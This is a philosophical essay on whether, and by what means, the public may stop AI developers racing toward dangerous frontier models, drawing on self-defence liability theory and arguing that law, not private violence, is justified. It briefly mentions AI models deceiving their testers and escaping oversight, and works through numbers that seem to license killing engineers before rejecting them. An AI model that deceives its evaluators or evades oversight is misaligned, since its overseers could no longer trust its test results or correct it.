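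If a racer will kill people, the upper limit on force gives it little protection from these measures, even on the accounts that take excuses most seriously. By Bazargan's formula, a racer that is only 1 percent responsible for a harm that will kill 1,000 people is liable to harm equivalent to ten deaths, which is much worse than losing a business. Rodin adds that when people are defending something irreplaceable, such as a life, minimal responsibility can be enough for liability. When they are defending property, he thinks liability should vary with responsibility. An excuse should therefore help a developer more if its model threatens to cause financial losses than if it threatens to kill people. A low probability of harm would also change these calculations.

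An excuse protects a developer more when the public can choose between several ways to stop it. The calculation about the arm and the finger generalizes to the rule that the public should accept one unit of harm if this spares the racer more than 1/*w* units, or more than five units if *w* is 0.2. When the racer is a company, the harm falls on executives, employees and shareholders, who are responsible to different degrees. Harm to a junior engineer should usually have a higher weight than harm to the chief executive who set the schedule. A measure that cuts dividends may therefore be better than one that cuts wages by the same amount.

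The gentler measure may take longer to work. If a government gives a company three months to wind down a project, employees can look for other jobs and customers can find other suppliers, but the public lives with the danger for three more months. That delay may be reasonable if the dangerous training run is a year away, but not if the company is about to start it. Similarly, V would not have to wait even a few seconds if A's finger were on the trigger.

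A gentler measure may also deprive the public of some of the benefits of AI. Suppose the government could remove the danger either by closing one company or by delaying new models across the industry for six months. The delay would let the company survive and keep its place among its rivals, but everyone would wait longer for useful products. The public might owe an excused company a short wait for better office software. It would be much harder to justify asking sick people to wait for a drug that could save them, because they have done nothing to become liable and their losses count in full.

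The lost benefits also give the public a reason to hesitate before stopping a developer at all. Like McMahan's terrorist who will later disarm a bomb, a developer that could cure a disease is just as liable for endangering people as one that couldn't, but the public should weigh the loss of the cure when deciding what to do.

Compensation is harder to justify, at least for the company as a whole, because people have no claim to compensation for harm to which they are liable. If a racer would otherwise kill many people, its financial losses will probably all fall within its liability, and the public will owe it nothing. If its losses exceed its liability, as in the example with the combined justification, the racer has a claim only for the excess.

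The rule for sharing harm doesn't require the public to reimburse the company either. Taking a dollar from taxpayers and giving it to the company moves a loss from the company, which is liable, to taxpayers, who are not. If the dollar matters equally to both, the payment increases the weighted total of harm whenever *w* is below 1. A payment is required only if it helps the recipient much more than it hurts the taxpayers. This could be true for a technician who has lost a job and is about to lose a home, but it is unlikely for a wealthy shareholder. A person in quarantine has a better claim than either of them because that person has done nothing wrong.

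A government might still offer a company money to stop sooner or with less resistance. It would not owe the company this money, and the offer could draw new companies into the race in the hope of getting the same deal. The payment also would not settle what the company owes others. McMahan treats liability to force and liability to pay as separate, which is why the owner of a cabin may bill someone who broke in to survive but may not fight them off. Likewise, a developer that stops in time to avoid any use of force may still owe money for harm it has already caused.

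### Who should pay first

The criminal who coerces A is much more to blame than A is, so it seems unfair for A to bear all the harm involved in saving V. Ford discusses a similar case, from Robert Fullinwider, in which mobsters kidnap Smith's children and threaten to kill them unless Smith kills Jones. The mobsters park across the street to make sure Smith does it. Lawrence Alexander argues that if Jones could make Smith relent by killing the mobsters, Jones should kill them rather than Smith. But once Jones has killed Smith, the danger to Jones has passed, and Jones may not then kill the mobsters in self-defense.

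The person most to blame is not always the right target, though. Rodin compares two cases. In the first, from McMahan, a corrupt sheriff tricks and coerces a farmhand into trying to kill the mayor. McMahan thinks the mayor should kill the sheriff rather than the farmhand. In the second, a health minister knowingly endangers the public by committing a fraud that bankrupts the hospitals, and one of them releases a dangerous psychopath, who attacks you. You can save yourself by killing the psychopath or by using the minister as a human shield. Rodin thinks you may kill the psychopath but not the minister, even though the minister is more responsible. He tentatively suggests that this is because the sheriff and the farmhand are part of something like a chain of command, whereas the minister and the psychopath have no common purpose. Without such a connection, defenders should normally direct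 force at the person closest to the harm.

If this is right, any harm from stopping a company's dangerous work should fall first on the directors and executives who order it, and then on the engineers who go along with it to keep their jobs. Rival companies don't share a purpose in this way, since each would be happy for the other to give up. So the public should stop a dangerous project at the company that runs it, rather than punish a competitor merely for making that company feel it had to hurry.

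Financial costs are easier to divide than physical harm. McMahan's rule that the most responsible person should bear all of the harm applies only when the harm can't be divided. If one company had deliberately threatened to ruin another unless it skipped its safety tests, a regulator could make the first company pay 80 percent of the cost of putting things right and the second 20 percent. The second company's excuse would reduce its share but not eliminate it.

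If two companies coerce each other into racing and are equally responsible for the race, they should split the burden of stopping it equally. Each can say that it would have stopped but for the other, so neither has a stronger claim that the other should bear more. If one company started the race or turned down a workable truce, it should bear more. Either way, their dispute is no reason to shift the burden to the public, which put no pressure on either of them.

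Mutual coercion also weakens each company's right to use force. Rodin imagines someone who provokes a man with diminished responsibility into attacking, in order to kill him and plead self-defense. The provoker may not kill the man, though anyone else the man attacked could. A company that helped push its rival into dangerous work would have a similar but less extreme problem if it sabotaged the rival's data center and claimed self-defense.

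Stopping all the competing companies together may harm each of them less than stopping it alone would. Suppose a company that stops alone loses 10 units, 3 from delayed sales and 7 from customers who leave for its rival. If both companies stop, customers have no rival to switch to, and each company loses only 3. The public then removes two dangers by causing 6 units of harm in total, instead of removing one by causing 10.

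A joint halt also removes most of the excuse. A company that secretly trained a banned model could no longer say that competition had left it no choice, as long as inspectors were keeping its rivals from doing the same. The company's interests would then count for less, closer to a villain's, and the public would have to accept less harm to spare it. If the inspections were poor and its rivals were cheating, the company could again claim part of the excuse.

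## Imposing a risk, and being one contributor among many

So far the racer has mostly been a single threatener who, like A, will certainly kill people unless someone stops it. A real developer imposes only a risk of catastrophe, and its rivals, staff and suppliers also contribute to that risk. The danger may also not exist, in which case anyone who uses force against the developer is attacking someone harmless.

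### The careful driver

In McMahan's standard case of blameless risk, a man keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously. One day a freak accident sends the car out of control toward a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with the driver inside. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed, because he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance of losing control. The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, but walking doesn't endanger other people.

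Many people would like to exempt an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an emergency. McMahan cannot find a principled way to do this without also exempting a parent taking a child to the doctor, then someone taking a sick dog to the vet, then someone driving to a philosophy talk. He also thinks reaching the emergency isn't important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. A developer who hopes to cure cancer is in much the same position as the ambulance driver.

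Seth Lazar objects that the pedestrian, like the driver, knew that cars can go out of control. Since both took part in ordinary traffic, he asks why they shouldn't toss a coin to decide who lives. That is a reasonable question about pedestrians, but it helps developers very little, because nobody can avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone the way a pedestrian can avoid a busy road.

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, starts with a puzzle about foresight. A homeowner flips a light switch and, by an extraordinary coincidence, causes a deadly flash in the house next door. Both the homeowner and the driver could have imagined causing such harm, but would be astonished to learn they were about to. Burri proposes that an activity foreseeably imposes risk if people may do it only when they observe certain duties of care. Drivers must get proper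 training and slow down in bad weather, but there are no such rules for light switches.

Even so, Burri doubts that the driver is liable. She argues that it is fair to make people bear the results of their choices only if they knew what those results might be and had substantially equal opportunities to choose something else. There must also be independent moral reasons for attaching that particular consequence to the choice. She concludes that if the same thing makes people liable in just and unjust societies alike, it is probably culpability, which is close to Ferzan's view. Her conditions would protect someone who has to drive to keep a badly paid job more than they would protect the head of an AI company, who had plenty of other options. The conditions are also easier to meet when the law announces a penalty beforehand. No engineer took the job knowing that they might be killed for doing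 it, whereas a company that has read the statute knows it may be fined for unlicensed training.

Quong exempts the driver for a different reason. Careful driving benefits nearly everyone, including people without cars who rely on buses and deliveries, so he thinks nobody has a right that others refrain from it. The pedestrian may still defend herself, but only under an agent-relative permission, and the driver may then fight back. Frowe replies that a risk has to be justified by the good that the particular act is likely to do, so the good done by ambulances and delivery vans can't justify somebody else's trip to the movies. She would let people take small risks for their own ends if they bear the losses when things go wrong. Most people think that a careful driver who crashes into a neighbor's fence should pay for it, however useful driving is in general. By the same reasoning, the driver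 in McMahan's case may not fight off the pedestrian, because she would then die from a risk he took for his own ends.

Frowe's reply is persuasive about who should bear the harm, but it is harder to accept that the driver has no complaint about being killed. Tadros, in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, holds that the driver is liable to some harm but not to death. Killing him would then need a combined justification of the kind Bazargan uses, and this seems the best description of the case.

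### Whether frontier AI resembles driving

If people must put up with careful driving because it benefits nearly everyone, developers can ask for the same tolerance, since AI also benefits people who will never train a model. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) makes a comparison with driving that is much less favorable to developers. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and this driver, unlike the developers, at least asked for your consent.

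Frontier AI may pose a far larger risk than driving. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, while a 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 67 years of road deaths. Societies also recover from road deaths. And most people who face the risk of road crashes impose a similar risk on others when they drive or take a bus, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

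The driver in McMahan's case has also done everything that makes driving safe. A developer probably cannot do the equivalent. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise once people are using a model, and that test results can't be trusted if the model is clever enough to deceive its testers. A developer might take all the known precautions without knowing whether they are enough. The comparison with driving works better for ordinary AI products, whose failures are limited and familiar, than for frontier models.

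Developers can reply that frontier AI might also prevent catastrophes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because humanity faces many other threats that AI might help address. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, though he doesn't propose a limit himself. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50 percent after 35 releases.

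Aaronson can accept that risk for himself, but not for everyone else. Häggström concedes that requiring each individual's consent would give everyone a veto and stop most large engineering projects. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That standard is fair, and driving roughly meets it, since voters can change the speed limit or take away licenses.

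### Paying for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers what a community may do about acts that might hurt someone but probably won't. If it allowed them all and made people pay for any damage afterward, everyone would live in fear, and some victims could not be compensated. Banning them all would forbid many acts that would have done no harm. He proposes that the community may prohibit a dangerous act if it compensates people whom the ban seriously disadvantages. For example, it may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, though that person might never have had a seizure at the wheel, but it should then help with the cost of getting around.

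Nozick restricts this compensation to activities that most people do and that matter a great deal in ordinary life. He doesn't want the public to pay people for not playing Russian roulette on others, or for giving up an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. Training a frontier model is more like the manufacturing process than like driving. If the public banned it, the company's executives could still do what nearly everyone else does. So even on the principles of Nozick, a libertarian who worried a lot about prohibiting harmless acts, the public would probably owe a frontier developer nothing for stopping it.

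Nate Soares, who wants an international halt to advanced AI, thinks developers should pay each person in advance for endangering them, since no insurance policy could pay out after an extinction. In the discussion of his post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he argues that risking other people's lives or property without being able to cover the loss is an indirect kind of theft. He admits that the scheme is underspecified, but his point is that even people who dislike government regulation have reason to object to what developers are doing.

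One commenter estimated the price of the risk at about $100 billion a year for the whole industry, valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output and taking the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 to be 0.38 percent. That estimate leaves out the value of human life. The commenter also noted a loophole that would let a company carry on as before by offering everyone a slightly larger share of some imagined future wealth. Another commenter observed that some people would refuse any sum, so a single holdout could make the risk uninsurable.

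Financial markets might deal better with disasters that leave survivors than with extinction. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of frontier AI and proposes catastrophe bonds, which could also push labs to adopt stricter safety standards. Investors who buy such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they have a reason to find out how likely it is. A bond against extinction would give them no such reason, because they would lose everything whether or not they had bought it.

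Soares and Nozick differ over who has to pay whom. It is fair for people who want more safety from the risks of ordinary life to pay something for it, but a few companies that create a new risk to everyone's life should pay the people they endanger.

### How large the risk is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A year earlier, Häggström had put the risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

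Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, have been far less worried. The figure of 0.38 percent by 2100 is their estimate from a 2022 tournament, in which AI experts put the risk at 3 percent. That was before the release of ChatGPT, so both groups may well think differently now. Still, Hubinger's 10 percent is about 26 times the superforecasters' estimate and covers a much shorter period.

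Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, and they look ahead a few thousand years. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
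3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason.

The sceptics argue that at least one of these stories is very likely. They can argue, for example, that intelligence is a collection of different skills and may not keep rising as a whole, or that a serious accident would frighten governments into a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond to each story. They argue that AI has kept improving, and that even systems of roughly human intelligence could be dangerous. Countries that all want the benefits of AI would have to agree to a ban. Powerful systems would compete with people for scarce resources, and human plans to control them would cause further conflict. Oversight would have to become more and more reliable as the systems became more capable. They conclude that an optimist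 would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk.

Moderate disagreement about each of the four protections can produce a large disagreement about the chance that all four fail. Suppose the protections fail independently and with equal probability. If that probability is 25 percent, all four fail 0.4 percent of the time, which is close to the superforecasters' figure. If it is 56 percent, all four fail about 10 percent of the time. The failures probably aren't independent, because the competition that makes a ban difficult also gives companies less time for oversight. This raises the chance that all four fail.

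Sceptics can also object that these numbers are considered opinions, not measurements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. This is a good reason not to rely on small differences between estimates, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since even an estimate of 0.38 percent implies about 30 million expected deaths.

### What a small change in the odds could justify

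Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and one lab's withdrawal from the race would cut it to 9.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000, would save an expected 8 million lives. If a rival takes the lab's place and does the same work, the expected saving is zero.

If an expected saving of eight million lives could justify killing AI engineers, it could also justify killing people who protest against AI. If killing 500 engineers were the only way to make the lab withdraw, the expected saving would be 16,000 lives for each person killed. On the face of it, even the limits on harming bystanders would permit this, because the good would be so much greater than the harm. The numbers grow further if we count future people. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future, and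 one chance in 1,000 of saving them all is worth ten trillion lives. Somebody who believed that protests against AI were raising the risk by 0.1 percentage points could use the same reasoning to argue for killing 500 protesters.

The most important limit is that the attack must actually reduce the risk. If there is an even chance that a rival will completely replace the lab, the expected number of lives saved falls to 4 million. If the killings made other labs more secretive and raised the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, the attack would cause 8 million expected deaths. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 26, and none of them can tell whether violence would raise or lower it by a tenth of a point. Häggström won't call a one-in-a-million risk of extinction morally prohibited solely because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, since philosophers still disagree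 about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. If that calculation is too unreliable to settle whether a company may release a model, it can't settle whether anyone may kill to stop the company either.

The second limit comes from liability. A careful driver becomes liable to be killed, if he does at all, only when his car is about to hit someone and killing him will prevent it. In the example, killing the engineers would save humanity in one case out of 1,000. In the other 999, killing them would prevent nothing, because either there would have been no catastrophe or the catastrophe would have happened anyway.

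This limit doesn't apply to milder force in the same way. The police may stop a drunk driver before the car swerves, and the stop isn't a mistake just because the driver would have reached home safely. Fines, licensing rules and bans address the risk itself, and if the harm never happens, the loss is mostly money and time.

One might also compare people's claims individually. Each member of the public would gain a one-in-1,000 chance of being saved, while each engineer would certainly die. You may not kill someone to escape a one-in-1,000 risk to your own life, so on this approach nobody has a strong enough claim to justify the killings. But the risks are tied together, so either everyone dies or nobody does. It seems wrong to treat a threat to 8 billion people as no more serious than the same threat to one person. The other two limits are more secure, because they hold even if the number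 of people at risk matters.

### When each contribution makes no difference

Developers often say that the race would go on without them. Even if this is true, it may not protect them from liability. In Bathtub, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer holds a victim down in an empty bath and offers $20 to anyone who will help. Each of 110 people pours in one liter of water, and 100 liters are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill at least one of them if this is the only way to escape.

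In Firing Squad, five riflemen are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only one rifle has real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun and can frighten the others off by shooting any one of them. If the only man in range has blanks, it is hard to believe that he is much better morally protected against being shot than the man with the bullets. A natural explanation is that he is trying to kill the prisoner, and a culpable attempt can be enough for liability. This explanation fails if the man knows he has blanks, because then he can't be trying to kill the prisoner.

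Saba Bazargan's explanation is complicity. He imagines a gang robbing a bank while their lookout, Bob, sleeps. The gang would have gone ahead without a lookout. When they threaten to kill a witness, a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others run. Bob has contributed nothing to the threat, but he joined the robbery intending to do his part. Bazargan thinks this can make him liable for what the others do. It would also explain why the rifleman who knows he has blanks but takes his place in the line could be liable.

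These cases undermine the excuse "if I quit, they'll just hire someone else", since one of the helpers could say the same about the water. The excuse is still relevant to whether harming the person who gives it would achieve anything, but that is separate from liability.

The comparison isn't exact, though. The helpers and the riflemen have joined a killing, and the robbers a serious crime, whereas the staff of an AI lab have joined a project to build a useful product that may also be extremely dangerous. Some of them work there to make the product safer. It would be harsh to treat a safety researcher as an accomplice in creating a danger they are trying to reduce, unless their work mainly helps the company continue. People who work under pressure from their employer are also less culpable than a man who helps with a drowning for $20.

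It is also uncertain whether a smaller contribution means less liability. Several writers on war think that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. Bathtub suggests the opposite, since someone who adds only one liter of the 110 still seems liable. Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. A person's knowledge and purpose may explain the judgments about civilians and Bathtub better than the amount contributed. A taxpayer whose money reaches a weapons factory has no murderous purpose, unlike someone who pours a liter of water into that bath.

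Frances Kamm argues that if force against each wrongdoer is proportionate when considered alone, force against all of them is proportionate too. If she is right, the victim in the bath may kill all 110 helpers if necessary, and there is no upper limit on how many of a lab's employees someone may kill. Many people find this unacceptable, especially when the attackers are not fully culpable. One solution is to require a combined justification for each killing. The harm beyond each person's liability then adds up, and at some point it outweighs the life it would save. Another solution is to hold that the deaths of liable people are still bad and can outweigh the reasons for killing them. Either would set a limit, but the limit would be much higher if everyone's life were at stake.

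A lab's staff might even be liable to be harmed in order to stop a different lab. Suppose Evelyn and Fred each hire a hit man to kill Wayne, and the two hit men arrive together. Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. It seems that he may do this, although each would be shielding him from a threat the other caused. But if people can be liable for threats they didn't cause, it is hard to say where their liability ends, and few would accept that a murderer is liable to be killed to prevent any murder anywhere. Evelyn and Fred also share a target, which companies that merely compete do not, so the case gives little support to attacking one company to stop another.

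### Engineers, investors and suppliers

An engineer who trains a dangerous model is close to the threat, while an investor or a chip supplier acts through other people. Distance alone is not a good defense. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Andy is shooting poisoned arrows at a victim. Annabel makes the arrows, and Annika dips them in poison and hands them to Andy. The victim can save herself only by shooting one of the two women, and they seem no better protected from defensive force than Andy is. In a political example from McMahan, an official has invented dishonest legal arguments that allow interrogators to use torture, and an innocent suspect could escape torture by harming the official. McMahan thinks the suspect may do so, because the official's advice is part of why the interrogator acts. A lobbyist who knowingly misled legislators to defeat a safety law would be in a similar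 position.

McMahan's official differs from a murderer's mother, who is also one of the causes of the murder. She could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would grow up to kill, but having a child isn't connected to the killing in the right way. Most shareholders are somewhere between the official and the mother. Someone who leads a funding round to pay for a dangerous training run has a direct part in that run, while someone whose pension fund owns a few shares has almost none and may not know about the shares.

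Suppliers can say they only enable what others do. Kaila Draper gives two cases that show why this might matter. In one, a villain will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In the other, he will kill you unless you tell him the code to a safe containing his gun, which he will then use to kill the innocent person. Many people think giving up the code is easier to justify. If they are right, a supplier under severe pressure could sometimes be justified where a developer under the same pressure would only be excused. But a chipmaker that sells to a reckless lab because the orders are profitable is under no such pressure. If it knows what the lab is doing and has no justification, its place in the supply chain may not reduce its liability.

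Tadros explains more simply why all these people can be made to bear some burdens. He thinks that if you have an enforceable duty to prevent a harm, others can usually make you do it without wronging you, even if it burdens you. This applies even to an innocent bystander who could stop a murder by accepting a minor injury. Causing the danger and being culpable for it each increase the burden a person may have to bear. On this view, a government could require a chipmaker to cancel a sale or a cloud company to cut off a customer, without first showing that either was to blame. It would not make a technician at the chipmaker liable to violence, because nobody has a duty to give up their life to reduce a risk slightly.

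### If the danger is not real

If frontier AI is harmless, people who attack a lab are like the resident who mistakes an innocent man on her doorstep for his murderous twin: they may have excellent evidence and still be wrong. On the responsibility account of liability, they are then the threateners, and the lab's staff may defend themselves. Quong thinks that a threatener's culpability does not affect how much defensive force is permissible, but Christie argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has no good grounds for this. If Christie is right, the staff might have to use less force against attackers who had studied the evidence than against attackers who had acted on a rumor.

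However, the innocent twin looks dangerous only because of their face, whereas some developers have told the public that their technology could kill everyone. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, discusses people who seem threatening but pose no real danger, such as an attacker whose gun has jammed or a bluffer with an unloaded one. McMahan and Frowe think such people can be liable to harm because they have culpably created a situation in which someone has to get hurt. Clark separates having a right from the benefits that normally come with it. A culpable bluffer keeps the right not to be harmed, so shooting them is still wrong in some way, but they lose the standing to complain, claim compensation, fight back, or have others defend them.

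A company that exaggerated the danger of its models to impress investors would be like the bluffer. If frightened people then damaged its equipment, the company would have little standing to complain, though there would still have been a reason not to damage it. But a company that warned the public honestly should not lose protection for doing so, because that would give developers a reason to hide what they know.

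But such a company goes ahead despite its own warning, and that counts against it. A developer that believes there is a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and continues anyway resembles the woman in Ferzan's example who pulls the trigger of a revolver that turns out to have an empty chamber. It cannot complain if people take its belief seriously, at least when they respond with a ban or a fine. An excuse makes more difference here than it did when the danger was real. If Clark's bluffer loses these protections by being culpable, a developer who acts under genuine duress should keep more of them. Employees who had good reason to think the model was safe should keep nearly all of them, since they are more like the innocent twin.

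A mistaken ban is much easier to correct than a mistaken killing. The government can lift the ban and pay for some of the losses. It would owe little to a company whose own warnings had prompted the ban, but it might owe more to one that had argued from the start, on good evidence, that its models were safe.

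## Whether force is needed, whether it would work, and who may use it

If a victim can escape safely through a back door, they may not stay and shoot their attacker, even if the attacker is liable to be killed. The necessity condition rules this out because leaving is a less harmful way to survive. A developer can object on the same grounds if a mob burns down its data center when a court order would have closed it. Whether the objection is fair depends on which alternatives were actually available and whether the fire would have prevented any harm.

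### What counts as an alternative

An alternative counts only if the defender can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an expert karate chop that would harmlessly knock out an attacker, which is not an alternative for a victim who doesn't know karate. Nor is a hidden trapdoor an alternative for a victim who has no reason to suspect it exists.

The gentler option may also be less likely to work. On the traditional view, a defender has to choose it only if its chance of success is at least as good. McMahan thinks this is too simple. Suppose ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer could kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100. Killing just one murderer would be certain to save them, but would also kill two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill all ten and accept the 1 percent risk of failure. In another of his cases,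 a slightly negligent person is about to paralyze a woman. Killing him would certainly prevent it, but McMahan thinks she ought to use a harmless method that would work 99.9 percent of the time.

McMahan makes such comparisons by treating the gentler option as the default and asking whether the extra harm of the harsher one is proportionate to the extra safety. Suppose a licensing law has a 70 percent chance of preventing a disaster, and seizing a company's computers has a 90 percent chance. The extra harm of the seizure then has to be proportionate to a 20-point reduction in the chance of disaster. It surely is if the disaster would kill thousands of people, even if the company has a good excuse, but the law is probably enough if the disaster would only cost some customers money.

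A public that can legislate has far more options than V, who has only a few seconds to act. Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, makes this point about criminal punishment, using a variation on Nozick's well. A woman works at the bottom of a well beneath a windy mountain path, and innocent people keep falling in. She could put up a fence or a safety net, but she never does, and every day she vaporizes dozens of people with her ray gun. Each time, she has no other way to survive, but her claim that she had to do it gets weaker every day she leaves the well open. Legislators are often in her position, because they can license training runs, pay for inspectors and negotiate with other governments years before a dangerous model exists.

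Suppose the public has wasted those years. Elzein doesn't think people lose the right to defend themselves by neglecting prevention. If a man never shuts his front door even though violent patients keep escaping from the research facility next door, he may still fight off the hundredth one, but leaving the door open becomes a more and more serious wrong. People also don't have to take every conceivable precaution, such as wearing armor in case someone stabs them.

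Jonas Haeg, whose work the encyclopedia describes, thinks that the attacker's culpability matters here. Against a culpable attacker, a defender may use the force that is necessary given her current options, even if she has just destroyed the Taser that would have made killing unnecessary. If the attacker isn't culpable, the defender's earlier choices make her defense harder to justify, though not always wrong. A fully excused developer could therefore complain, as a culpable one could not, that the public had years to pass a law and didn't. This complaint would be weak if it came from a company that had lobbied against the law.

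*Necessity and other-defence* (2024) argues that force can be unnecessary even if the person using it has no gentler method, because someone else may be about to stop the threat with less harm. In a variation on McMahan's case of the careful driver, the gentlest method the pedestrian has is to blow up the car, but a rescuer can and will trigger spike strips that stop it and merely injure the driver. The paper argues that the pedestrian may not blow up the car, because the necessity condition is meant to spare the driver needless harm, whoever inflicts it. The same reasoning applies to private citizens, who can vote and campaign but can't close a laboratory by statute. If the government was about to shut the company down, an arsonist can't plead that arson was the only method open to a private person.

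The words "and will" matter, though, because the argument assumes that the rescuer is willing to act. It allows victims who can't know this to go by their evidence. A government that could stop a dangerous developer but refuses to doesn't make private force unnecessary, so ruling out private force in that situation requires a different argument.

Philosophers also disagree about which alternatives force should be compared with. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers only other ways of averting the same threat, but Kieran Oberman would include all the ways of doing equal good. On his view, if a government could save as many lives by buying vaccines as by raiding a laboratory, and couldn't do both, it should buy the vaccines.

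### Whether a developer may resist unnecessary force

In a case that the encyclopedia takes from Frowe, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun and a parachute, and could jump to safety at little risk. Nearly everyone agrees that the victim should jump, but not on whether shooting the gunman instead would wrong him.

McMahan thinks that shooting the gunman would wrong him, because a person can be liable only to harm that serves some purpose, and killing him would achieve nothing that the parachute wouldn't. Frowe argues in *The Role of Necessity in Liability to Defensive Harm* (2016) that people can be liable to more than the least harmful means of stopping them, provided the harm is a means of averting the threat and is proportionate. On her view, shooting the gunman would be wrong, but he would have no right against being shot.

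One reason to side with Frowe is that McMahan's view seems to give a would-be murderer a right of self-defense. If the gunman isn't liable, then the victim who shoots at him is attacking him wrongfully, and he could apparently shoot back. McMahan accepts a small part of this. He thinks the gunman, or a stranger, may knock the gun out of the victim's hand and injure the hand, provided the victim could still escape. But he thinks the gunman may not kill the victim, because the gunman is more responsible for the fact that one of them will get hurt. The encyclopedia calls this last claim doubtful, since the victim's free choice to shoot makes the harm unavoidable.

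McMahan's answer depends on who is more responsible, so it changes if the threatener has acted on a reasonable mistake. Suppose his intended victim knows about the mistake and could safely walk away, but decides to kill him. McMahan thinks she is then more responsible than he is, and that a stranger may kill her to save him. Frowe's view is less convincing here. If someone could avoid being shot by a frightened homeowner by stepping aside, but killed the homeowner instead, the homeowner would surely have a complaint. Firth and Quong try to explain this complaint while keeping the idea that attackers forfeit rights. They say everyone keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting. Fabre (2022) suggests that Quong's account of necessity works differently for mistaken attackers than for culpable ones.

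An excuse gives a developer some extra protection against needless force. Suppose a mob sets out to burn a data center the night before a court is certain to close it. On McMahan's view, the guards may bar the gates and push people back, and the better the company's excuse, the more force the guards may use. McMahan would also allow some compensation for needless damage, though less than the full amount if the company was mostly to blame. On Frowe's view, the company might have no complaint about the fire, although the mob would still act wrongly. A cleaner trapped inside could complain on either view.

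### Yudkowsky's argument against private violence

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and critics had long said that anyone who believes this must favor violence. He replied that violence wouldn't prevent extinction.

Partial success helps less against extinction from AI than against most harms that activists try to stop. If protesters prevent one coal plant from being built, the world warms slightly less. But a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere, so a ban has to work everywhere. If someone stopped one researcher, another would make the next discovery a few months later, and if a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent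 of humanity. It wouldn't even give humanity 5 percent more time, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of people doing it. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

He thinks force could work if it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Taxpayers know who may use force against them and how to avoid it. Street violence comes from no known set of people and follows no known rules. An international ban would work like tax law, because anyone could avoid its penalties by not building the forbidden systems. It would also bind every company at once, so none would have to fear losing to a rival by obeying, whereas an attack on one company would leave that fear in place.

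One commenter on the post accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, it was defending rules that the king was breaking. States that exempt their own leaders from the law can be as capricious as any mob. This seems right, but it doesn't help an arsonist's case much. An arsonist has published no rules that a company could obey to avoid the next attack. In a country with working courts and elections, rule-governed force will nearly always come from the state.

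Yudkowsky's argument rests on facts about the AI industry, so it doesn't rule out private violence in principle. If only one person knew how to build superintelligence and nobody else could rediscover it, the argument would fail. The argument also depends on how much a delay is worth. Yudkowsky says that shutting down a little research leaves everyone dead "after slightly more time". But even in that case, a one-week delay would give eight billion people a combined total of about 150 million more years of life.

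McMahan imagines two murderers who are independently about to kill a woman who has only one bullet. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later. McMahan thinks shooting the first would be disproportionate, since he would lose his whole life so that she could live a moment longer. Frowe disagrees, because the woman would still be stopping that man from killing her. She says you may likewise kill a culpable attacker even if you are certain to die of an illness the next day. If Frowe is right, a dangerous company can't protect itself by pointing out that a rival would have done the same thing soon afterward. If McMahan is right, the length of the delay matters, and so does whether very small gains to billions of people can add up to a reason for killing someone. They probably can't, because nobody may kill a stranger to get one extra week of life.

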